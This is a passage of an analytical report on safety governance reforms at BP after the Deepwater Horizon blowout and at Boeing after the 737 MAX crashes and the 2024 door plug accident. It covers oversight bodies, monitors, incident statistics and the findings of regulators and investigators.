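Bly was an executive vice president and reported directly to Dudley. In the US Department of Justice and BP's *Joint Memorandum in Support of Proposed Guilty Plea* (2013), BP told a federal court that some of Bly's staff worked at headquarters and others inside its operating units, but that all of them had an independent reporting line to S&OR's own managers. Dudley said they could challenge line managers and had to approve appointments to safety-critical jobs, and that if they believed an operation needed to stop, "then it stops". They also audited whether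 each unit followed common standards, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP sets up safety division, restructures upstream*. Bly told staff in June 2011 that the department was fully operational, PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported.

S&OR's most concrete power was its control over drilling rigs. Before a rig could start work for BP, S&OR audited it and ran a "go/no-go" check of its equipment and any outstanding repairs. In early 2010, BP had planned precautions against major accidents only for the rigs it owned, although it did most of its drilling from hired rigs.

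BP linked pay to safety mainly through its bonus schemes. It tied senior US executives' bonuses to a company-wide score that included safety, and asked other eligible employees to agree on safety objectives with their supervisors. Managers could therefore lose money over poor safety performance, but that is a weaker protection than giving S&OR a direct say in their bonuses.

On paper, S&OR had more power than the process safety leader the Baker panel had proposed, who would have had no veto. But it was still not independent of the chief executive, who was responsible for profits as well as safety. Bly was also an awkward choice because he had led BP's internal investigation of the blowout while running the existing safety department, so he was poorly placed to ask why that department had not prevented it. Nigel Bowker, a former BP safety manager, welcomed the new department in The Wall Street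 Journal (2010) but said it needed enough staff, resources and attention from management.

### A failed test under the old and new structures

BP told The Wall Street Journal that the new arrangements would have prevented the Deepwater Horizon accident, because safety specialists could have vetoed the decisions that led to it. The last of these decisions concerned a negative pressure test. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well until oil and gas would flow in if the cement leaked, then closes the well and watches the gauges. If the cement has sealed the well, the pressure stays at zero. On April 20, 2010, it rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe, although a second line into the well showed no flow. The rig's leaders accepted a mistaken explanation for the difference and carried on.

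Under the old structure, BP's two supervisors on the rig, both from the drilling organization, oversaw the test. If they had judged it a failure, the crew would have had to stop and repair the cement. Nobody outside drilling had to agree that the well had passed.

After the accident, BP rewrote its procedure to require the people planning a test to set out which barriers it would check, what would count as success or failure, what to do after a failure and who was responsible for each decision. Rising pressure would therefore count as a failure unless someone could justify an exception. An S&OR specialist might challenge a supervisor who wanted to go on anyway. According to BP's spokesman, that specialist could go straight to Bly, who had the authority to stop the work.

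BP's claim that this would have prevented the accident is too strong. The supervisors thought the well was sealed; they did not override a safety specialist's warning. A specialist on shore could have objected only after hearing about the odd reading, and would then have had a few hours at most to act. The written criteria would probably have helped more than the veto, because they left people who were keen to finish less room to interpret the results.

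A veto is more useful for decisions that take days. MIT Sloan (2024) describes several key choices in closing the Macondo well that traded time and money against risk, including how to cement it. BP's later rules required both a regional and a global specialist to approve the basis of the design for a complex cement job, which they could do before pumping began.

### The 26 recommendations

Bly's investigators published their report on September 8, 2010, and BP accepted all 26 of its recommendations. The recommendations covered drilling procedures, technical skills, process safety on rigs and contractor oversight. The Belfer Center's *How BP Commission Dropped Ball* called them a "searing indictment" of BP before the explosion, because they asked for basic things such as clearer standards and better follow-up on problems found in audits.

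BP could count a recommendation as complete only after it had revised its rules, circulated them, trained people and checked by audit that staff were following them. This was a more demanding test than issuing a new manual, which was roughly as far as BP's Gulf drilling reforms had got by April 2010. In January 2013 BP was still working through the recommendations, but it had trained 711 technical staff in its new cementing practices and 624 in managing the barriers that keep oil and gas inside a well. It also required extra cutting blades in the blowout preventers of certain deepwater rigs, and outside checks of how those preventers were tested and maintained.

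BP's board hired an independent expert, Carl Sandlin, to assess progress. He had a clear list to check, but its four subjects were limited to the drilling business and did not include the cost targets that BP's executives had set for drilling managers.

### Monitors appointed under legal agreements

In January 2013 a BP subsidiary pleaded guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter, two environmental offenses and obstruction of Congress. The court imposed $4 billion in penalties and the legal maximum of five years of probation. One condition of the probation required BP to maintain, throughout that period, a safety organization with authority to stop any operation it considered unsafe.

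The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had also suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012. BP sued, and they settled in March 2014. The EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014) lasted five years and required BP to keep its board safety committee, its central drilling organization and the link between executive pay and safety. In return, BP could bid for federal contracts and leases again, including at an auction of Gulf leases the following week. Environmental groups condemned the deal and pointed out that the cleanup was unfinished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA lifts ban on BP winning federal contracts* (2014).

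BP paid for all four of the outside bodies that these agreements created.

| Body | How BP appointed it | Length | What it examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process safety monitor | With Justice Department approval | Four years | Deepwater drilling in the Gulf |
| Ethics monitor | With Justice Department approval | Four years | BP's code of conduct and its dealings with US agencies |
| Probation auditor | Under the plea agreement | Yearly reports | Whether BP met the terms of its probation |
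| EPA auditor | From candidates acceptable to the EPA | Yearly reports under a five-year agreement | Whether BP met the terms of the EPA agreement |

The process safety monitor had more leverage than the refinery monitor BP appointed in 2007, who reported to BP's directors. Regulators could treat a refusal to adopt the new monitor's final recommendations as a serious breach of the EPA agreement, though BP could dispute them first. The monitor made 113 recommendations in July 2015, and BP objected in August that they might go beyond the court's order, conflict with regulations or be unwise. The two sides agreed on 83 reworded versions and merged or dropped another ten. BP (2016) reported to the EPA that the Justice Department settled the remaining 20 in December.

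These negotiations may have improved the recommendations, since BP knew its own equipment, and regulators were writing new rules at the same time. The negotiations also took a long time. BP submitted its plan for the last group of recommendations on January 29, 2016, exactly three years into its five-year probation and almost six years after the blowout.

The EPA's auditor started with less access. Under the agreement, BP's own reports and certifications, together with the monitors' work, were expected to be enough for the annual review in most cases. If they were not, the auditor could ask for more records, and the EPA could order employee interviews with no BP representative present. Questions for BP's boards had to go through a BP official.

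BP published its own yearly progress reports, but the monitors sent theirs to the company and the agencies, and the EPA's auditor had to keep BP's non-public information confidential. It was therefore easier for outsiders to learn how many recommendations the process safety monitor had made than what the monitor had found. In 2015 the boards of BP and four of its US subsidiaries reviewed the first annual report under the EPA agreement and gave management no directions in response. That may mean the work was going well, but the boards could also have treated the report as a formality.

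BP's record already gave reason to doubt how much criminal probation prevents further accidents. When the Macondo well blew out, one BP subsidiary was on probation for the Texas City explosion and another for oil spills in Alaska. Neither sentence applied to drilling in the Gulf. The 2013 plea covered the Gulf, but its process safety monitor had no role in BP's refineries.

### Counting leaks, fires and explosions

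BP measures process safety mainly by counting losses of primary containment, meaning escapes of material from the pipe, tank or vessel that should hold it. Tier 1 events have the most serious consequences, such as an injury to a worker, a costly fire or a release above a set quantity. Tier 2 events are less serious, and both tiers are lagging indicators, which record failures only after they happen.

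The earliest figures, from BP (2012), cover losses of containment of every size. The same source also gives the hours employees and contractors worked.

| Year | Losses of containment | Hours worked (millions) | Losses per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 658 | 440 | 1.50 |
| 2009 | 537 | 390 | 1.38 |
| 2010 | 418 | 423 | 0.99 |
| 2011 | 361 | 374 | 0.97 |

The number of losses fell by about 120 a year in 2009 and 2010, before S&OR was operating, and by 57 in 2011. The rate per hour worked barely changed in S&OR's first year, although the 2010 rate is probably too low because thousands of people were working on the oil spill that year. Most of the improvement came too early for S&OR to have caused it.

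BP reported that its key safety measures, including process safety events, were better in 2015 than in 2014 or five years earlier. It had 16 Tier 1 events in 2016 and 18 in 2017 (BP, 2018). Its latest reports combine Tier 1 and Tier 2 events in the headline figure, which fell from 38 in 2024 to 27 in 2025. These three sets of figures measure different things, so they do not form a single trend.

Buying and selling businesses also affects the count. BP planned to sell about $38 billion of assets between 2010 and 2013, partly to pay for the spill, and in February 2013 it sold the Texas City refinery to Marathon Petroleum. Selling a plant removes its future leaks from BP's figures without making the plant any safer. Buying one should add its leaks to the figures, but BP left two newly acquired US businesses, Archaea Energy and TravelCenters of America, out of its 2023 safety data. BP's note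 to the figures says it was still integrating their reporting.

Tier 1 and Tier 2 events fell by 29 percent between 2024 and 2025, more than the company's shrinking size can explain. BP's workforce fell by 7 percent, to 93,700, according to BP (2026), and its oil and gas production fell by about 4 percent. The drop in events might be due to chance. If such events happened independently and at a constant rate, the number of events in two consecutive years would differ by 11 or more about one time in five.

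A leaked internal study of BP's refining and petrochemicals business covered 500 high-risk incidents and found that poor management or use of engineering information had caused or contributed to 15 percent of them. It put BP as much as seven years behind rivals such as Shell in managing that information, according to *Slack management exposed BP to high safety risk*. BP had written the study with IBM and the engineering firm WorleyParsons, and Greenpeace passed it to reporters. The article also reported that BP's safety record had improved since 2010 and that none of its employees had died at work in 2014 or 2015.

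### The 2022 fire at Toledo

On September 20, 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two BP employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. It began with a problem in a unit that treats naphtha, a flammable liquid. As control room operators tried to deal with the problem, it spread to other equipment, and liquid naphtha flowed into a drum that normally held only fuel gas. When workers drained the drum, more than 23,000 pounds of naphtha escaped and formed a vapor cloud, which ignited. *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024) puts the property damage at about $597 million, including the loss of use of the refinery.

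The operators had received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, or about five a minute. The agency found that the alarms overwhelmed and distracted the operators and delayed their response to the critical ones, Chemistry World reported. The agency also criticized the refinery's safeguards against overfilling, which depended heavily on people noticing a problem and reacting in time. BP had investigated a related incident in the same part of the refinery in 2019 but had not added safeguards to prevent another.

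The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) compares the Toledo fire with the Texas City explosion. At both refineries, flammable liquid overfilled equipment and escaped while operators struggled to understand what was happening. Toledo's operators had also given some of the most negative answers in the Baker panel's 2006 survey of safety culture.

One fire in the 12 years after Deepwater Horizon does not prove that BP's central reforms failed, since even a well-run company may have a serious accident, and this one killed far fewer people than Texas City. But a central department with its own specialists and auditors should have been able to follow up a warning like the 2019 incident. The investigators also examined the use of stop-work authority at the refinery. As on the Deepwater Horizon, people had to recognize during a confusing event when to use it.

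BP's yearly event count is a poor measure of how severe an accident like this is, since a fire that kills two people and a modest leak can each add one to the total. BP no longer owned the refinery when the CSB published its report in June 2024. The agency addressed four recommendations to the new owner and three to organizations that write industry standards, but none to BP.

### The department and the committee since 2015

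In 2015 S&OR was still reporting to SEEAC, the board's safety committee, which met six times that year and held four joint sessions with the audit committee. The legal requirements to keep these arrangements were due to end with BP's probation in January 2018 and the EPA agreement in March 2019. BP kept a safety committee on its board and later renamed it the safety and sustainability committee.

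BP's central safety job has changed more. In March 2020 the company made Fawaz Bitar senior vice president for health, safety, environment and carbon, a post he still held in November 2025, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Biography* (2025). Bly had been an executive vice president, a more senior rank, and his department had concentrated on safety and operational risk. Bitar has relevant experience, including seven years as head of BP's global operations, and a doctorate on human performance in safety management. His lower rank may make it harder for him to resist a senior executive who wants work to continue, although safety specialists may still have the power to stop it.

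That could matter because BP is cutting costs again. In 2025 it made $2 billion of what it calls structural cost reductions, which counted for 25 percent of the formula for executives' annual bonuses. The formula also included process safety events, and BP did better than its target for them. Its refineries were available slightly more of the time than in 2024, so there is no obvious sign yet that the cuts have damaged its equipment. But maintenance cuts can take years to cause an accident, as they did at Texas City.

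Four people died while working in BP's US retail business in 2025, two of them struck by passing vehicles during roadside repairs. Chief financial officer Kate Thomson told investors that BP had then stopped offering roadside assistance next to moving traffic (MarketBeat, *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*). The directors who set executive pay also lowered the bonus score from 1.63 to 1.59 out of a possible 2.00 because of deaths at work, according to BP.

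## A board safety committee and its sources of information: Boeing from 2019 to 2023

Boeing turned first to its own directors, whereas BP had invited outsiders to examine the company after Texas City. In April 2019, a month after the second 737 MAX crash, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg asked the board to form a committee to review how Boeing designed and developed its airplanes, as he announced in *Statement from Boeing CEO Dennis Muilenburg*. The committee's chairman was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other three members included the chief executives of the drug company Amgen and the utility Duke Energy.

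These directors, whose review Boeing called independent, belonged to a board whose own oversight was in question. In September 2021 the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn allowed most of a shareholder suit to proceed. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash and ignored warning signs after it. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. The Baker panel had examined BP's directors as well as its refineries, but Muilenburg asked the Boeing directors to review only design and development, which left out both the board and manufacturing. A manufacturing mistake later led to the January 2024 accident in which a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight.

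The committee finished in August 2019, and the full board adopted its recommendations. Boeing published them on September 25 (Boeing, 2019). They included a new safety organization, a single chain of command for engineers, and a rule that the chief engineer must see every safety report. The directors also wanted Boeing to work with airlines to re-examine its assumptions about how pilots use a flight deck. Five days later, Muilenburg announced that he was carrying out the recommendations.

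### The committee and the chairman

The board had already created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August. Its first members were Giambastiani, who had spent his career on nuclear submarines; Lynn Good of Duke Energy; and Lawrence Kellner, a former head of Continental Airlines. All three knew heavily regulated industries, but none had made a career of designing or building aircraft.

The membership later became more specialized. By early 2023, Kellner's four colleagues were a former head of GE's aircraft engine business, an executive with more than 20 years in aerospace, a former United Airlines pilot who had also been the US Air Force's inspector general, and an admiral who had run the US Navy's reactor program. BP's committee had no comparable drilling specialists before the Macondo blowout.

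Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) gave the committee oversight of everything from design to maintenance, including the company's dealings with the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Members had to be independent of management. They could consult any employee and hire outside experts at Boeing's expense, but the charter gave them no permanent staff. The committee met six times in 2022.

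On October 11, 2019, the board removed Muilenburg as chairman, a post he had held along with that of chief executive since 2016, Fortune (2019) reported. The new chairman, David Calhoun, became chief executive in 2020, and Kellner succeeded him as chairman while remaining on the safety committee. The board also began to require an independent chair that year. A chief executive who also chairs the board can shape what the directors discuss, so separating the roles removed one obstacle to hearing bad news, but it gave the directors no new source of information.

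### Safety staff and engineers

Boeing moved about 50,000 engineers into one organization under the chief engineer, Greg Hyslop, who reported to the chief executive. This gave engineers a chain of command separate from the managers of each airplane program.

As part of the same structure, Boeing put Beth Pasztor, a 34-year company veteran, in charge of a new Product and Services Safety organization and had her report jointly to Hyslop and the Aerospace Safety Committee (Boeing, 2019). Her staff would investigate accidents, anonymous safety concerns and complaints of undue pressure. She therefore had an independent reporting line to the directors, although the engineers whose work her staff examined also reported to Hyslop.

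In January 2021 Boeing created the more senior post of Chief Aerospace Safety Officer for Mike Delaney, who sat on the company's executive council and reported regularly to the committee and the full board. Delaney's office absorbed Pasztor's organization. The heads of Boeing's divisions, the chief engineer and FAA staff met every week to review safety reports, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2022). The report describes an office separate from day-to-day business, but it doesn't mention a power to halt production, like the power to halt drilling that BP gave its central safety department.

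### Safety in executive pay

From 2020, Boeing could take back bonuses from executives whose misconduct or negligent supervision compromised safety. The safety committee also advised the directors who set executive pay about which safety measures to use and how individual executives had performed.

These measures had little weight in the bonus formula. In 2022, financial results made up 75 percent of the company score at target, and five operational goals shared the other 25 percent: product safety, employee safety, quality, climate and diversity. Product safety contributed about 4 percent of the annual award, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which an outside panel wrote at the request of Congress and finished in February 2024.

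Boeing missed its 2022 goal for reducing rework, meaning repairs of earlier defects. In its annual statement to shareholders, Boeing attributed this partly to supply problems and to many workers being new to the company or their jobs. Executives lost the part of their bonus tied to quality, but good financial results could more than make up for it.

### Employees who approve aircraft for the regulator

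The FAA must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, but under delegated certification it authorizes a manufacturer's own employees to do part of the checking. The current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from a 2005 rule, and Boeing received its first authorizations in 2009. On large airliner projects, manufacturers' employees routinely handle more than 90 percent of certification work, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*.

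Boeing's engineers prepare evidence that a design meets a particular rule. An authorized Boeing employee, called a unit member, examines the evidence, may witness a test, and decides on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies. Other unit members inspect parts and finished aircraft. While doing this work, unit members are legally separate from Boeing and must act independently of it. But Boeing still pays them, and a refusal may delay their colleagues' project. Boeing had more than 1,000 unit members at the time of the FAA panel's review.

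In a 2019 internal survey, 40.1 percent of the unit members who responded reported interference with their work. Boeing made several changes to protect them:

- In 2019 its directors recommended that the ODA unit report to the new safety organization.
- In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's administration from its design engineers and business divisions.
- It later grouped engineers who did a lot of certification work under supervisors with regulatory experience.
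- In 2022 it set up an ombudsperson, reporting to Delaney, to advise unit members who had concerns.

Under a 2020 law, the FAA also gave every unit member a named contact at the agency, whom they could reach without going through Boeing's managers.

By May 2022, the share of respondents reporting interference had fallen to 13.9 percent. The share who feared retaliation for reporting it fell less, from 37.1 percent to 24.1 percent. These figures are encouraging, but some of the change may come from how the surveys were done. Boeing ran the 2019 survey itself, while an outside firm ran the later one and developed its questions with the FAA. In June 2022, the FAA was still concerned enough to renew Boeing's authorization for three years instead of the usual five.

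The FAA panel agreed that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference, but found that some of the change existed only "on paper". Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones, and the written procedures the panel reviewed still described the previous structure. Managers could still punish a unit member through salary decisions or the rankings used to choose whom to furlough. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced the engineer's pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's certification work.

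### From the factory floor to the board

Boeing preferred that a mechanic who suspected, say, that a wing had the wrong fasteners report it through Speak Up, a confidential online channel it launched in 2019. Pasztor's organization would review the report, and a serious case could go to the weekly meeting of senior managers. Hyslop and Delaney had to make sure that the Aerospace Safety Committee heard about significant problems. The committee's chair went over the agenda and papers with senior management before each meeting, and the committee reported to the full board afterward.

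Speak Up reports did reach the committee at least some of the time. In the August 2026 opinion dismissing a later shareholder suit, Zurn cites a presentation to the committee about a report of "possible incorrect fastener installation" on a 777-9 wing.

But the FAA panel found that employees generally preferred to tell their managers. Some did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous, and many did not understand which reporting system to use. Telling a manager may be the quickest way to get a single defect fixed, but managers did not consistently enter these reports in the safety management system, so the people looking for patterns across factories might never see them. Boeing could also assign managers to investigate concerns raised by employees whose pay and promotion they controlled. The panel based these findings mainly on surveys and more than 250 interviews, which do not show how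 many concerns never reached the safety management system.

The number of reports is hard to interpret, because more reports could mean that workers trusted the system more, that they were finding more defects, or both. Safety and quality reports rose 32 percent between the first quarters of 2021 and 2022, and a Boeing safety executive took this as proof that the reforms were working, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Works To Rebuild Safety Culture*. By the same reasoning, Boeing should have been worried when managers told the safety committee in December 2023 that Speak Up had received fewer reports that year than in 2022. Boeing says reporting then almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

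### Four kinds of report

Zurn describes four kinds of report that the safety committee received at its meetings between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Report | What it contained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Measurements of known safety and quality risks, and efforts to reduce them | Allegations in June 2022 that workers had wrongly certified manufacturing steps |
| In-service safety | Recent incidents involving Boeing aircraft, their causes and Boeing's response | A possible loose part in April 2023, after someone used the wrong tool |
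| System implementation | Progress in introducing the safety management system, including Speak Up | The fall in Speak Up reports in 2023 |
| Special attention | Other matters that needed the committee's attention | An increase in rework, reported in June 2023 |

The risk register included some useful leading indicators, such as the amount of foreign object debris (for example, tools or scraps that workers leave inside an aircraft). Boeing hid objects in planes to test whether its inspectors would find them. The in-service reports covered problems that had already reached customers. Boeing aimed to tell the committee or the board about significant incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable.

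All four sources came from management. The charter made Hyslop and Delaney responsible for briefing the committee at every meeting, with enough information "to understand management's judgment". Directors who want to challenge that judgment need more, such as evidence from someone who disagrees with it. Boeing's audit committee met privately with the company's outside accountants after every meeting, but the safety committee's charter did not provide for an equivalent outside safety auditor. The directors did visit factories, however, and could have hired their own experts.

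The opinion may make the reporting to Boeing's board look more thorough than it was, because both sides had reason to emphasize how much information the board received. The shareholders wanted to show that directors had seen many warnings, and Boeing's lawyers wanted to show that directors were well informed. Neither side had much reason to look for problems that were never reported to the board.

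The directors did hear about problems with stamping. Workers stamp a record to certify that they have completed a manufacturing step, and a false or mistaken stamp can hide unfinished work. In 2022 managers described allegations of improper stamping to the safety committee as a "moderate" risk and presented two plans for dealing with them. In their annual compliance report to the audit committee that year, they listed new training, simpler instructions and an analysis of the causes. In the 2023 report they wrote that stamping violations had held steady since 2021 and that the measures had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement".

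Zurn concluded that managers were working on a known risk and that the reports did not require the board to act. That may be right under Delaware law, which makes directors liable only for bad faith. It is less reassuring about safety, because managers had rated the risk, chosen the remedies and judged the results, and the directors had no separate assessment they could use to decide whether patience was justified.

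### Who set the pace of production

At every full board meeting, managers reported on the production targets and the safety and quality risks of Boeing's commercial airplane division. In December 2022 they marked staffing, quality, suppliers and the condition of the factories as yellow or red risks to their plans for the 737 MAX. The division had aimed to build 38 of the planes a month by the end of 2022 but had postponed this target to mid-2023. In April 2023, with suppliers still causing disruption, managers told the board that the plan was "proceeding with manageable risk".

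Boeing paid some attention to the risks, delaying production increases and pausing 737 production three times in 2022. But the managers who presented the production plan also told the board whether its risks were acceptable. The safety committee's members heard these presentations as members of the full board, and the committee's 2021 charter gave it no specific role in setting production rates.

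Boeing had detailed procedures for using its safety management system to evaluate product safety decisions, but the FAA panel found none for identifying which business decisions could affect safety or how to evaluate them. Raising the production rate, for example, is a business decision that can lead to more mistakes when the workforce is inexperienced.

The board has since given the committee more regular contact with people below the chief executive. Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) requires the committee to offer private sessions to the heads of safety, quality and manufacturing and to the ombudsperson. The committee must also review the handling of Speak Up reports at least twice a year. The 2021 charter allowed private sessions and let the committee invite anyone it liked, but did not require either. Neither version mentions production rates.

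## What inspections and the 2024 door plug accident showed about Boeing's reforms

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a section of wall that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX shortly after takeoff. By then, the FAA panel that Congress had ordered after the two 737 MAX crashes had nearly finished its review of Boeing. Boeing's reforms therefore had two outside examinations within a few months. The panel read the company's procedures and questioned its staff, while accident investigators traced how the airplane had left the factory with parts missing.

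### The panel ordered by Congress

The panel first met in March 2023. The FAA chose its members, who included a NASA psychologist working on safety culture but also the manager of the FAA's own Boeing certification office. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and interviewed more than 250 people at the FAA and six Boeing sites. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* sets out its 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

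The panel's method had weaknesses. Boeing and two labor unions had run the surveys, and the panel mostly interpreted the sentiment of the answers. It did not make the kind of numerical comparison between sites that the Baker panel had made for BP's refineries. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. Confidentiality agreements kept the company's internal documents out of the published report.

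The panel saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else. Boeing's written procedures followed international standards, but many employees could not explain the safety management system or their own part in it. The procedures also kept changing. When Boeing revised its main manual between 2022 and 2023, it described the changes only as "Major Rewrite". Employees in every kind of job doubted that the program would last.

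Boeing could show little evidence that the program was working. It counted how many people had completed safety training but did not measure what they had learned. When the panel asked for measures of whether the new protections for unit members were effective, Boeing produced none.

The panel credited Boeing with improving its safety training each year, moving from abstract lessons to realistic scenarios. It also credited a "champions" program that taught groups of employees about the safety management system so that they could explain it to their colleagues, and it welcomed the reorganization of unit members. But the risk of retaliation through pay and furlough rankings remained, and some unit members told the panel that after they raised concerns, their bosses had begun to treat them differently or had given them new assignments they had not asked for. FAA staff said their own managers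 had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled FAA specialists and unit members without consulting them.

The panel's section on Boeing's directors relies mainly on the company's 2023 statement to shareholders. The statement mentioned safety often, but product safety counted for little in annual bonuses. The long-term incentive program required executives to complete safety management training, which does not measure whether Boeing's airplanes were safer. The panel interviewed one director, and none of its 27 findings concerned the board's own oversight.

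The FAA later accepted all 53 recommendations. Forty-four were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### How an airplane left the factory without four bolts

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, reconstructed the airplane's history from factory records, text messages and interviews. It published its findings in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). The door plug rested against 12 stops on the airplane's frame, and four bolts kept it from sliding up and off the stops. Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that built the fuselage in Wichita, Kansas, installed the plug and its bolts in July 2023. The fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, on August 31.

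1. On September 1, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets next to the plug. One of Spirit's own suppliers had installed them, so Spirit's crew at Renton had to replace them.
2. On September 6, a Spirit contract mechanic certified that he had replaced the rivets. Boeing's inspectors found that he had only painted over them, and Spirit later said he had confused the airplane with another one. Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, and Boeing disagreed. Meanwhile the airplane kept moving down the production line.
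3. On September 18, someone opened the plug to give Spirit access to the rivets, which meant taking out the four bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for reinstalling the bolts and required an inspection afterward. A message in the factory's tracking system the previous evening had said that any removal "needs to [be] written first", but nobody created the record. The one door mechanic with experience of opening plugs was on leave.
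4. On September 19, after the door team's shift had ended, someone closed the plug without its bolts. In a photograph that workers sent one another that evening, the three bolt positions in view are empty.
5. On September 20, a quality inspector gave the final approval for the area after checking that the paperwork for the rivets was complete. She did not look at the airplane, and by then wall panels covered the plug.

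After Boeing delivered the airplane to Alaska Airlines, the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch over many flights, until it came free at about 14,800 feet above Oregon. The two seats closest to the hole happened to be empty, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

Investigators never learned who had opened or closed the plug. Everyone they asked said they did not know, and Boeing kept its factory security video for only 30 days.

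### A known weakness in the factory

Boeing's instructions for removing parts were more than 50 pages long and listed more situations in which workers did not need to record a removal than situations in which they did. Boeing had rewritten them 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023 they came up in 16 regulatory compliance cases, nine of which Boeing had reported itself. Employees submitted 35 reports about them through Speak Up between January 2019 and April 2024. Boeing sent out 12 alerts about removals from 2020 to 2023, including a reminder to all employees eight weeks before someone opened the door plug.

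The new safety management system had identified this problem. In June 2023 Boeing began a formal risk assessment of removals, which was still unfinished when the plug blew out. But the assessment had started only after years of violations, and the system did not yet fully cover the 737 line. Boeing had usually responded to violations by clarifying the instructions and reminding people to follow them. Each clarification made the instructions longer, and the FAA accepted these remedies without making sure they had worked.

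Boeing's workforce had also become less experienced. The company raised 737 production from fewer than ten a month at the low point of the pandemic to between 30 and 38 before the accident, and it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. An executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to 25 or 30 percent in a decade. Four of the five door team members interviewed by investigators had worked on 737 doors for less than two years, and none of those four had ever opened a plug. They had trained largely by watching colleagues do routine jobs.

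Boeing did not formally assess the risk of relying on so many inexperienced people, even though veteran workers were reporting by early 2023 that the newcomers needed more training. Boeing reviewed its readiness before each production increase, but the NTSB found that in these reviews the company checked whether it had enough parts and workers and did not consider which hazards might cause an accident. The FAA panel had noticed the same gap in Boeing's procedures for business decisions.

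Investigators interviewed 15 people from the production line, including mechanics, inspectors and front-line managers. None could explain what a safety management system was, and most thought "safety culture" meant preventing injuries at work, a confusion much like BP's before the Texas City refinery explosion.

Several people mentioned pressure to meet deadlines, but most did not consider it excessive, and none said they had been told to do work beyond their abilities. Confusion and inexperience therefore explain the accident better than a decision to cut corners. This conclusion is tentative because the people who handled the plug have not come forward to explain why they did not record the work.

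### What the directors had heard

The court record in the later shareholder suit makes it possible to compare the accident with what managers had been telling Boeing's board.

| Part of the accident | What directors had heard |
|---|---|
| A Spirit supplier installed faulty rivets | Regular reports of defects in Spirit's fuselages; in October 2023 the board approved a $100 million investment in Spirit |
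| The door team had little experience | Boeing had a "[n]ew and inexperienced workforce" and was working on training |
| The airplane moved on before Spirit had fixed the rivets | Regular updates on work that crews did late and out of sequence |
| A mechanic certified work he had not done | Stamping violations had not fallen despite new training and simpler instructions |
| Nobody created a removal record | The FAA had sent Boeing notices of compliance actions |

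The directors had heard about almost every factor in the accident, but as separate and fairly general risks. The last row matters most because a removal record would have prompted someone to check the bolts. Zurn noted that the shareholders had not shown that directors knew what the FAA's notices were about. If the directors did not know, a problem that had generated dozens of reports lower in the company reached them only as a line about regulatory correspondence.

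The stamping problem is less closely connected to the accident than it seems. Boeing's inspectors caught the false certification of the rivets the same day. The final approval on September 20 was a more serious failure, because the inspector confirmed that the forms were complete but not that the airplane was. A board that tracked only the number of improper stamps could have seen that number fall and still missed this weakness.

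The safety committee met within a day of the plug blowing out and twice more the following week. Some of its members visited the Renton factory on January 18. In April, managers presented the committee with the first version of a plan to improve safety and quality.

### The regulator's audit and the production cap

The FAA grounded 171 airplanes of the same model. By the end of January, airlines had inspected nearly all of them and found bolts in every plug they checked. The missing bolts were therefore a rare mistake, but the FAA had wider concerns. On January 24 it stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production, which in effect capped output at 38 airplanes a month. It also began a special audit of Boeing and Spirit, and by March 4 it had alleged 97 violations of its requirements, including failures of manufacturing quality control.

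The FAA's routine audits had alleged 95 violations (68 at Renton and 27 at Spirit's plants) in the 12 months to September 2023. The special audit found about as many in two months. The comparison is rough, since the count depends partly on where and how hard inspectors look. But it suggests that the FAA could have found many more violations before the accident if it had looked as hard as it did in the special audit.

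None of the 68 routine findings at Renton concerned the removal instructions, although FAA inspectors knew the history of those instructions. The FAA assigned only five inspectors to the 737 program. It used risk scores to decide how often to audit factories, but Renton's size alone guaranteed it the highest score, so the score could not show whether the factory was getting worse. The agency also normally destroyed enforcement records after five years, which made a ten-year pattern hard to see.

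In June 2025 the NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the accident was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. It named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor and made 11 recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing. The Transportation Department's inspector general had reached similar conclusions about the FAA in October 2024, after a two-year audit of the agency's oversight of 737 and 787 production. The FAA promised changes, with target dates running from September 2025 to March 2028.

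### Changes on the factory floor

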